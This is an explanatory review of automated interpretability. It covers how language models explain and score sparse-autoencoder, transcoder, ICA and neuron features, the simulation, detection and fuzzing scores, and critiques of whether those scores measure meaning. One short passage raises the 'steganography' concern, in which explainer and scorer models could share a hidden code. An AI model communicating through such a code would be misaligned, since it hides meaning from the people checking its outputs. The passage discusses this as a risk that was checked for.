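# Explanation scores from language models as a semantic standard for judging sparsity and other feature proxies

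## How features are explained and how explanations are scored

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe what happens inside a neural network and to check those descriptions. The network under study is the *subject model*. A language model acting as *explainer* reads passages that activate an internal unit of the subject model and writes a short account of what the passages have in common. A language model acting as *scorer* uses that account to predict where the unit will be active in other passages. The *explanation score* measures how well the predictions match the unit's real activity. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure at OpenAI and applied it to single neurons. Researchers have since applied it to *features*, which are units that a separate network extracts from the subject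 model. They compare average scores to decide which extraction method yields more meaningful features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small open model whose activation vectors have 512 entries. Individual entries, called neurons, are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept corresponding to a direction in the space of activation vectors instead of its own neuron. The directions overlap slightly, which does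 little harm as long as few of the concepts occur at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering such directions. Its encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list h, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of h is a feature (some papers say "latent") with an activation value on every token, and an SAE's features together form its dictionary. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives 16,384 to 262,144 features as the typical size, with fewer than 1% of them above zero on any one input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a much larger dictionary, with 16 million features, on GPT-4.

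Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the feature activations, weighted by λ. Researchers care about L0, the average number of features active on a token, but a count changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient for training, so the loss uses the sum instead. Because this penalty depends on activation size, the network could lower it by making the features' direction vectors long and the activations small, so Cunningham and colleagues had to fix the vectors' length. Gao and colleagues point out that the penalty also pulls every positive activation toward zero. Their TopK variant has no penalty. It keeps the k largest features on each token and sets the others to zero, which fixes L0 directly.

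### Why sparsity and independence are only proxies

This loss uses measurable quantities that don't refer to meaning, because nobody has a list of the subject model's true concepts to compare features against during training. Sparsity is a reasonable choice if the superposition hypothesis is right. When a model has many concepts and each is rare, a dictionary that reconstructs every vector from a few units has a good chance of finding them.

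But a dictionary can be sparse and meaningless. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an autoencoder with unlimited features of which exactly one is active at a time. It can have a separate feature for every possible activation vector, which gives perfect reconstruction and the greatest possible sparsity but no structure. Optimizing for sparsity can also distort real concepts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measures one such distortion, called "feature absorption". Since every pig is a mammal, features for "pig" and "mammal" both fire on a pig. Replacing "mammal" with "mammal except pigs" is sparser because only the "pig" feature then has to fire.

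Statistical independence is a proxy of the same kind. Independent component analysis (ICA) first rescales the activation vectors so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, then rotates the axes until the values along each axis look as little like a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) as possible. The resulting axes might be meaningful because, as Liu and Han (2026) explain in *ICA Lens*, a direction that responds selectively to certain tokens should look less Gaussian than a random direction. But being non-Gaussian doesn't show what a direction responds to, or whether a person would recognise that as one thing, so Liu and Han annotated samples of their components by hand to find out.

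Kim and colleagues observe that SAE studies typically inspect only around a hundred features by hand, out of dictionaries with tens of thousands, and that no ground-truth explanations exist for the rest. Researchers therefore began using language models for this work.

### From activations to an explanation

The first step is to run the subject model over a large body of text and record where each feature fires. Cunningham and colleagues took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and rescaled each feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a web corpus, in batches of 256. The choice of text determines which features can be explained. In a dictionary of 131,000 features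 for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never fired on that sample, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

Studies differ in which examples they show the explainer. Bills and colleagues ran the subject model on 50,000 texts and drew examples from the 20 that activated a neuron most, according to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). Cunningham and colleagues also ranked the top 20 fragments and passed five of them to GPT-4. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens each, and preferred a mix of weak and strong activations.

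The explainer then writes an explanation of the feature. The prompt used by Paulo and colleagues puts special brackets around the tokens on which the feature fires and lists the strength of each activation after the passage. One worked example in the prompt brackets "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and gives the answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Explanations like this cost about $200 per million features.

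An explainer will produce a fluent explanation for any set of passages, even if they have nothing in common, so the explanation has to be tested. A scorer tests it by making predictions about passages that the explainer didn't see. The score depends on what the scorer is given, what it has to predict, and which passages the researcher selects.

### Simulation

The oldest of the scores asks most of the scorer, which researchers call a simulator in this setting. It receives the explanation and a passage, and for every token it returns a number for how strongly the feature should fire there. With a for the true activations, p for the predictions and bars for averages, the simulation score is the Pearson correlation

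r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)² )

where each sum runs over all the tokens of all the test passages pooled together. A perfect match gives 1, and predictions that bear no linear relation to the truth give 0. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, notes a convenient property of this formula: multiplying the predictions by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score as it was. A simulator has to get the relative heights right and can ignore the units.

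Scores varied among the first features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries. The explanation "parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, one about the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly below zero, which would mean no relation. In 2023, OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and stated that the vast majority scored badly, with a little over 1,000 at 0.8 or higher.

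Bills and colleagues considered another test more direct than the correlation. They replaced the subject model's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much its output changed. That test takes a lot of compute, and according to Atkinson and Feucht, the team mostly relied on the correlation, which they had found to be a fair substitute.

A second compromise concerns the choice of passages. Simulation is slow, so researchers can test each feature on only a small sample. Cunningham and colleagues used ten fragments per feature, 640 tokens in total. Because features fire rarely, ten random fragments would have contained no strong activations for most features, leaving almost nothing to correlate. They instead used *top-and-random sampling*, taking five fragments from the very top of the feature's activation range and five at random from those on which its activation varied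 at all.

Atkinson and Feucht mention another reason for including the passages that activate most strongly, from earlier work on neurons. A neuron with several unrelated meanings has no short correct explanation, and including its strongest passages lets researchers see how the method might perform if that problem were solved. However, the resulting score describes an artificial mixture of text. When Cunningham and colleagues repeated their scoring on random fragments alone, the scores fell considerably, but SAE features still scored higher than ICA and the other alternatives, most clearly in the early layers. They consider random text the better test in principle, if the sample is large enough.

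### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues wanted to score millions of features, and simulation was too expensive at that scale. They also objected that sampling for simulation concentrates on passages where the feature fires, which they estimate make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text, while an explanation should help a reader tell those passages from all the others. They proposed treating an explanation as a binary classifier. They argue that this loses little information because an SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, and predicting only "on" or "off", with one average value for "on", would already account for most of its variance.

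In *detection*, the scorer receives the explanation and five unmarked passages in mixed order, and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are bracketed, and the scorer judges whether every bracketed token fits the explanation. In positive items, the brackets mark tokens where the feature fires.

Fuzzing uses more than one kind of negative item. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, described an early version that put the wrong brackets in passages that do activate the feature, on tokens where it is silent. Scorers were very bad at spotting these. The published settings for *eleuther_fuzz*, a score on the feature-browsing website Neuronpedia, instead put random brackets in passages where the feature does not fire. A scorer can often reject such a passage by its subject matter, without identifying the right token,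 so two fuzzing scores may measure rather different skills.

The usual measure for both tests is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of positive items answered "yes" + share of negative items answered "no")

Chance level for balanced accuracy is 0.5. EleutherAI's early detection test had 50 activating passages and 20 others for each feature, so a scorer that always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5. Some researchers instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of positive items that get a "yes"). Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 shifts with the ratio of positive to negative items in the test. If the scorer gives a degree of confidence, researchers can also use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item receives a higher confidence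 than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is again 0.5. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses the log odds of the scorer's "Yes" against its "No" as the confidence, and has two language models each test the explanations that the other wrote.

The savings are large. The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates for scoring 100 passages per feature with Llama 70B. It also gives the rank correlation between each cheap score and simulation over 800 explanations of Gemma 2 9B features.

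| Score | Passages as the scorer receives them | What the scorer returns | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Plain text | A value for every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | – |
| Fuzzing | Some tokens in brackets | Yes or no per passage | $676 | 0.75 |
| Detection | Plain text | Yes or no per passage | $588 | 0.44 |

The lower price for simulation applies only when whoever runs the scoring model can see its probabilities for the prompt tokens, and companies with closed models do not provide these probabilities. The Pearson correlations, 0.74 for fuzzing and 0.46 for detection, are almost the same as the rank correlations.

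Paulo and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.75 and 0.44 to what the tests have in common. Simulation of a sparse feature and fuzzing both depend largely on picking the right tokens, whereas detection depends on recognizing the kind of passage. Fuzzing is therefore a tolerable replacement for simulation, while detection is closer to a different measurement. A good rank on detection only moderately predicts the rank on simulation.

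An explanation's score can vary widely between methods. One of the 800 explanations, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. In fuzzing, the scorer sees brackets around "is needed" and can tell that the words fit the explanation. In detection, it has to decide whether the feature fires in a passage without brackets, and nearly all ordinary English passages contain linking verbs. Another explanation, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer can easily recognise a bracketed web address, but simulation requires it to predict which fragment of the address the feature fires on. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

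The examples given to the explainer can matter as much as the test. For one Gemma feature, the passages that activated it most strongly led to an explanation about buffers, things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Passages from the whole activation range led to a broader explanation that also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. For another feature, the strongest passages worked better. They led to a clear explanation about food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both tests, while a random selection led to a muddled one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54.

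### A worked example

Leo Gao, who co-wrote the 2023 neuron study, found a neuron that fires on "stop" in phrases such as "don't stop", and noticed that explanations for such neurons tended to be too broad. EleutherAI later used a version of this example, which is small enough to calculate by hand, to describe the two ways an explanation can fail.

Suppose that a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", always with strength 1, and that the explanation is "the word stop". The test passage is "Don't stop now. The bus stop is near us", which has ten tokens if "Don't" and the full stop count as one each. The feature fires only on the first "stop", but a simulator that follows the explanation predicts a firing on both. The average activation is 0.1, and the average prediction is 0.2. The numerator of the correlation is 1 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.8. The sums of squared deviations are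 0.9 and 1.6, so the denominator is √(0.9 × 1.6) = 1.2. The score is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67.

If "bus station" replaces "bus stop", the feature still fires once and the simulator now predicts that one firing, so the score is 1.0. The explanation has not changed and is still wrong about bus stops.

An explanation that is too narrow can also score 0.67. For example, the explanation might be "the word stop after don't", and the text might be the ten tokens of "Don't stop now. She won't stop for us." The feature fires on both occurrences of "stop", but the simulator predicts only the first. The score matches the broad explanation's because correlation treats true and predicted activations symmetrically, but here the error is a missed firing instead of a false one.

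These calculations assume a simulator that does exactly what the explanation implies, but real simulators vary. When Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations to three scorers, the median simulation score was 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.29 with Llama 70B and 0.26 with Llama 8B. An explanation score depends on the scorer and the sample of text as well as on the feature and the explanation.

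## The case for explanation scores as the semantic standard

Researchers can treat the explanation score as a standard even though it varies with the scorer and the test passages, because they mostly use it to compare dictionaries. A weak scorer or an easy set of passages should affect every dictionary in a comparison to a similar degree. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares a standard SAE on Pythia-1.4B with a modified version called "bypass". For the most important features of the standard SAE, the mean AUROC was 0.551 when a Qwen model wrote the explanations and a Mistral model scored them, and 0.669 when the two swapped roles. For the modified version, the figures were 0.732 and 0.743. The modified version scored higher both ways, though the size of the gain depended on which model did which job. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B it scored lower than the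 standard SAE, so the test can also give unfavorable results for the method researchers are proposing.

### Prediction as evidence of meaning

Suppose an explainer describes a neuron as responding to loud sounds, and a scorer given only this description can pick out new passages on which the neuron fires. Those passages must share something that the words "loud sounds" convey. No description would work this well for a neuron that responded to several unrelated kinds of text, since any wording would be too narrow or too broad. A description that fit the explainer's examples only by coincidence would fail on new passages. If many features have a high average score, the most obvious cause is that they respond to things people have words for.

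Two language models might share a kind of code, which would let an explanation predict activity well, and so score highly, without meaning anything to a person. Atkinson and Feucht call this concern "steganography" and report that Bills and colleagues checked for it by asking people, who preferred the explanations with higher scores.

The argument also matches what researchers want from a dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, lists three conditions for a useful decomposition. The first is that people can describe which inputs activate each feature, in a way that makes sense on a diverse dataset. The second is that they can describe what each feature does to later parts of the network, and the third is that the features together account for a significant portion of what the layer does. An explanation score directly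 measures the first condition. Bricken and colleagues also used human ratings, but nobody can rate millions of features by hand.

OpenAI made the same point about scale when it published the neuron explanations, and added that the method should improve as language models do, since the average score rose with the explainer's capability. At the time, GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. A low score is therefore harder to interpret than a high one, because the feature may have no describable meaning or the explainer may have missed it.

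OpenAI also interpreted the score in absolute terms, treating an explanation that scored at least 0.8 as accounting for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". This is a stronger claim than saying that one dictionary scores higher than another, but it covers only the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly.

### Why reconstruction error and L0 are not enough

Explanation scores are hard to train on. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) note in *Interpretability as Compression* that human and automated ratings are not differentiable and are often too slow to collect. Researchers therefore train on sparsity and use explanation scores afterwards as a check.

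In most of machine learning, researchers can use an easily measured quantity, such as the loss on test data, to tell whether a method works. Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent for SAEs and didn't find a satisfactory one. The training loss is little help. Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries with many different weights on the sparsity term and got a smooth trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, with no bend in the curve to mark one setting as the right one. Reconstruction error alone is even less informative. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activation vectors vary most, can rebuild every vector perfectly if it keeps all its components, but those components are hard to explain.

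Bricken and colleagues also have an argument that sparsity doesn't guarantee meaning, which comes from their attempts to train language models with sparse neurons. Imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Every text contains exactly one of four equally common patterns, A, B, C or D, and each pattern is followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty, but it has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The average loss is

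¼ · 0 + ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron instead fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The second arrangement predicts better, so training favours a neuron that responds to two unrelated things. L0 can't exceed 1 in either case. An explanation score could tell the two neurons apart, because only the first has a simple description. The example involves a language model trained to predict tokens. SAEs minimise squared error instead, and Bricken and colleagues don't expect them to have this problem. But the example still shows that a unit can be as sparse as possible and mix two meanings.

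### Changing the subject model's activation function

Bills and colleagues trained subject models with different activation functions, the rules that turn a neuron's summed input into its output. One was a sparse function, which leaves most neurons at zero. They found that changing the activation function could improve explanation scores. This was early evidence that the score depends on the structure of the subject model as well as the skill of the explainer.

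In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested the idea in a controlled setting by training small five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. In the sparse model, each layer has 8,192 neurons in its MLP (the part that processes each token separately), and only the eight most active can fire on a token. GPT-4o mini explained 100 random neurons and then classified 20 new passages for each, ten on which the neuron fires and ten on which it does not.

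| Model | Mean accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The comparison at equal width matters most because it separates the effect of sparsity from the effect of having more neurons. Against the dense model with equal loss, the sparse model scores about three and a half times as far above chance, which is 0.5 (0.366 above, compared with 0.105). Korznikov and colleagues describe this gain as 43%, which measures the scores from zero instead of from chance. They also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs or the moral at the end of a story.

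This result can hold alongside Bricken and colleagues' conclusion that forcing activations to be sparse doesn't produce clean neurons, although the two seem to conflict. Some neurons could still be mixed even with an average of 0.866. Korznikov and colleagues sampled active passages in proportion to activation strength, so they could have missed a second meaning that appears only at weak activations. TinyStories is also far simpler than web text.

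The experiment supports a ranking of models, at least on this kind of text. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which scored every neuron of one model with GPT-4o mini, states the general inference that a higher average score "suggests better overall neuron interpretability". Korznikov and colleagues go further and conclude that each neuron in the sparse model has a single meaning. An average score can't establish that for any particular neuron, and they inspected only 20 neurons by hand.

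### SAE features against PCA and ICA

Most of the early case for SAEs rests on one comparison by Cunningham and colleagues. They took 150 features from each of five sources in Pythia-70M's residual stream, the running activation vector that each layer reads and adds to. The sources were their SAE, the vector's individual entries, random directions, PCA and ICA. GPT-3.5 simulated the activations. An earlier forum post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, ran a similar comparison on the first 40 to 150 features in each dictionary instead of picking promising ones.

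ICA was the best of the alternatives, and the individual entries did no better than random directions. ICA optimises statistical independence instead of sparsity, so the experiment uses the explanation score to compare two proxies. Cunningham and colleagues attribute ICA's result to its preference for values that don't follow a bell curve, since interference from many other features should add up to roughly a bell curve. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Across their dictionaries, the score's correlation with positive skew was about 0.2, and its correlation with kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, was between 0.15 and 0.24.

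SAE features scored far higher than the rest in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer the improvement was minimal. The ranking therefore holds for only part of one small model and doesn't establish that sparsity is the better proxy everywhere. ICA was also at a disadvantage. Because it converges slowly, Cunningham and colleagues ran it on only about 4 million activation vectors, while PCA got as much data as the SAEs.

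The late layers also show a limit of the score. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well there, or that late features may be just as meaningful but harder to explain from the text that activates them. Late features may be harder to explain this way because they are more complex and because their effect on the next token describes them better. One of their case studies supports this second reading. A feature in the last layer fires on text inside parentheses, and the tokens it promotes most are all versions of the closing parenthesis. The explainer never received information about such effects, and the scores don't show which reading is correct.

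Cunningham and colleagues also tested their features without relying on a language model's judgement. They gave Pythia-410M sentences like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and replaced the activations of selected features with those from a sentence with a different name. They then counted how many features they had to replace to shift the model's output toward its output for the other sentence. This took fewer replacements with SAE features than with PCA components, and a dictionary trained without the sparsity term had no such advantage. The result independently supports ranking SAEs above PCA, but the test didn't include ICA.

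### Transcoders against SAEs

By 2025, researchers were using the cheaper scores to choose between methods that are both sparse. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared SAEs with transcoders. An SAE takes the output of an MLP and rebuilds that same output. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, again through a small number of active features, so it has to imitate what the MLP does. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

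f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, received 40 passages per feature, four from each tenth of the activation range. The same model scored each explanation on 50 passages that activate the feature, five from each tenth, and 50 that don't. Detection and fuzzing scores cover about 500 features per dictionary, but simulation scores cover only 50 because of the cost. The table gives the results with 32 active features per token.

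| Subject model | Method | Fuzzing (%) | Detection (%) | Simulation | Increase in model loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | SAE | 74.6 | 70.2 | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| | Skip transcoder | 86.4 | 80.9 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-410M | SAE | 78.4 | 72.7 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| | Skip transcoder | 89.5 | 83.8 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 77.2 | 71.7 | 0.34 | 1.50 |
| | Skip transcoder | 85.7 | 79.4 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
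| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 80.5 | 75.8 | 0.35 | 1.60 |
| | Skip transcoder | 84.6 | 79.6 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The last column shows how much worse the subject model's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. This comparison is better controlled than the one with PCA and ICA. Both methods have the same number of features, and TopK fixes the same L0 for both, so a difference in L0 can't explain the gap. All three scores agree on all four subject models, though the gap on fuzzing shrinks from about 12 points on Pythia-160M to 4 on Gemma 2 2B.

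The plain transcoder's results, obtained without the linear path, are evidence against judging by reconstruction. On Pythia-160M it scored 85.4% on fuzzing, well above the SAE's 74.6%, but it increased the model's loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. A researcher who looked only at the loss would have preferred the SAE.

The transcoders' features were easier to describe but not clearly better on other tests, which is a reason not to read too much into the ranking. In the transcoder study, Paulo and colleagues found similar feature absorption in the two methods, although those results were noisy, and similar performance on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to classify text by properties such as sentiment or language. They still recommended that researchers working on MLP outputs switch to transcoders.

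Korznikov and colleagues provide something like an independent check on explanation scores, because their measurement involves no language model and gives the same ranking. In their sparse model, the output of an MLP is by construction a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron, so they could measure how well each method recovers those vectors. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match was 0.709 for a transcoder and 0.465 for an SAE (1 would be a perfect match in direction). The order stayed the same when they varied the sparsity and used two other SAE designs. The result covers only one layer of one small model, but a semantic standard ought to produce this sort of agreement.

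### A standard column in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues made the explanation score a routine measurement by including it in SAEBench, a set of eight metrics that they applied to more than 200 SAEs. These SAEs covered seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0 from 20 to 1,000. SAEBench lists the score under "interpretability" and has other metrics for reconstruction, concept detection and how cleanly features separate different concepts.

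The protocol is a variant of detection. For each SAE, it samples 1,000 features that fire at least sometimes on 2 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. GPT-4o mini explains each feature from passages with the active tokens marked. Some of these passages are the feature's strongest examples, and the rest are sampled with a weighting that favours strong activations. The scorer then gets 14 new, unmarked passages of 128 tokens in shuffled order and predicts which ones the feature fires on. Two are among the feature's strongest, two come from the weighted sampling, and ten are random. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. The whole procedure takes about nine minutes for an SAE with 16,000 features.

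The ten random passages serve as the negatives, and a feature that rarely fires will not fire on nearly all of them. A scorer that always predicted that the feature would not fire would then score 71%. EleutherAI's early detection test had the same problem of unequal numbers of positives and negatives. One misjudged passage also moves a feature's score by 7 percentage points, but it moves the average over 1,000 features by less than a hundredth of a point, so the protocol is much better suited to ranking dictionaries than to ranking the features within one.

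Karvonen and colleagues report that sparser dictionaries often do better on the explanation score, and that scores generally rise with the number of features, though Cunningham and colleagues had seen little change with dictionary size. But less sparse dictionaries (those with higher L0) have better reconstruction and less feature absorption, and for most designs a larger dictionary makes absorption worse. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a reasonable compromise, and advise comparing new methods at several levels of sparsity because many of the metrics depend strongly on it. The ranking of designs also depends on the metric. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail at once, do slightly worse than their competitors on sparsity and reconstruction but much better at separating concepts.

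Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that explanation scores often fail to separate one SAE design from another. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) had already used simulation scores to compare three designs across 154 SAEs, pooling SAEs of very different sparsity. Their baseline scored much worse, although its mean was clearly above zero. Explanation scores work well for distinguishing SAE features from cruder alternatives, but less well for choosing the best of several similar SAEs.

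Explanation scores can also show that a method using less compute doesn't harm interpretability. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE for several neighbouring layers instead of one per layer, which cut training compute by up to half. They scored 64 random features per SAE on detection and fuzzing and found interpretability about the same or slightly better. Showing no harm is a weaker claim than a ranking, but it still needs some care, because a score that can't distinguish good SAEs from slightly worse ones would give the same result.

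### What the case assumes

The argument from prediction holds only if the scorer succeeds because of the explanation. If the scorer can identify the active passages without it, say because they look different from the random ones, then even an uninformative explanation can score high. The passages also have to represent the feature's activity fairly. A test that uses mostly strong activations and unrelated negatives leaves out the borderline cases, where a wrong explanation would be easiest to catch.

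The comparisons assume that the scorer's faults affect every dictionary about equally. This assumption fails if one method produces more features that are easy for language models to describe, such as features that fire on a single token. It also fails if sparse features score higher just for being sparse, which may be a problem for the comparison with PCA and ICA but is less of a concern for the comparison with transcoders. The differences between dictionaries also have to be larger than the variation from rerunning the procedure with a different sample or scorer.

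Explanation scores support absolute claims only if further conditions hold. The scorer has to interpret an explanation as a person would, and the passages that activate a feature have to be enough to establish its meaning, even though Bricken and colleagues listed the feature's effects as a separate condition. Features that reflect nothing the model learned should not score highly, which researchers can check by scoring features from a model with random parameters. The score also has to stay independent of the training objective, because a dictionary optimised for high scores would get them whether or not its features had become more meaningful.

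## The case that predicting activations does not measure meaning

Critics of explanation scores doubt that predicting where a unit fires measures meaning. A feature that fires on every comma is perfectly predictable, but describing it reveals almost nothing about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) even obtained interpretable features from transformers with random parameters. Conversely, a feature will score badly if it tracks something real that nobody can put into one sentence, such as a token's position or a step in an algorithm. A feature may also fire on one kind of text and push the model's output toward something else, which a test of inputs can't detect.

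### How accurate the highest-scoring explanations are

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined the explanations that OpenAI's method rated most highly. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, which is the top 0.6%. In their observational test, they treat an explanation E as a set of strings, written ⟦E⟧, and interpret it as a strict claim about the neuron's activation a(q) on any string q:

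a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧

The explanation "years between 2000 and 2003", for example, stands for the strings "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003" and other ways of naming those years. The explanation is wrong if the neuron fails to fire on a string in this set or fires on a string outside it.

To find cases where an explanation applies but the neuron doesn't activate, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that each explanation covers and put each one in a sentence. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. To find cases where the neuron activates but the explanation doesn't apply, they searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covers them.

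The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that their explanations covered (precision), and the explanations covered only 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired (recall). The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. The explanations therefore contain information but are far from accurate. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

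The correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1. All 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. Within that range, though, explanations with higher scores did not tend to be more accurate. The test is also stricter than OpenAI's claim requires, since the claim covered only a neuron's strongest activations. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing, so weak responses to unrelated text probably lower the recall.

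They also show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". With top-and-random sampling, the five strongest passages all contain "2000" and the other five are random. The explanation loses points only if "2001" appears in a random passage. If a share n of all passages contains it, the probability of this is

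1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of exposing the error, so the explanation gets a perfect score more than 99% of the time even though half of what it covers is wrong. Sampling strings from ⟦E⟧ would reveal this immediately.

### Whether the model uses what the explanation describes

Even an accurate description of a neuron's inputs could name something the model never uses. For example, a neuron might be active whenever a year appears, even though nothing later in the network depends on that neuron. Huang and colleagues therefore also treated explanations as causal claims and tested them by intervention.

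The test takes two prompts, such as "The year after 2023 is" and "The year after 2000 is". The researchers record the neuron's activation on the second prompt, then run the first prompt with that value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024. In general, with b for the prompt being run, s for the prompt that supplies the value, and M[a ← a(s)] for the model with the swapped activation, the explanation requires that

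output of M[a ← a(s)] on b = output of M on s

The method uses tasks that the model otherwise solves perfectly, so that a failure counts against the explanation. Huang and colleagues chose numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of the explanations (27%). The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital.

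One neuron may have little effect alone, so they swapped groups. They ranked neurons by the explanation score for a concept and swapped the top 1%, then the top 6%, and so on up to all of them. For comparison, they swapped equally large groups of random neurons, and groups of neurons chosen for high activation on the concept's tokens and low activation on other tokens.

Groups of neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random groups on most tasks. They did better on numbers, but still far worse than groups chosen directly by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

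The comparison with activation-based groups limits what follows from this result. Those groups were also chosen by what the neurons respond to, without any intervention, and they had strong causal effects. Activity on inputs therefore helped find causally important neurons, but turning that activity into a sentence and a score lost most of the information. The study also covers neurons in one older model rather than SAE features, and Huang and colleagues warn against extending their results directly to other architectures.

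Huang and colleagues also object to using natural language for explanations, and this objection applies equally to SAE features. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's data contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. The score depends partly on which reading the scorer uses. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for explanations that people rely on for technical decisions.

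### Descriptions based on outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that a description based on its inputs only partly captures. The feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but when researchers raise its activation, the model produces text about war. Together, these suggest that the feature represents war as a figure of speech, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

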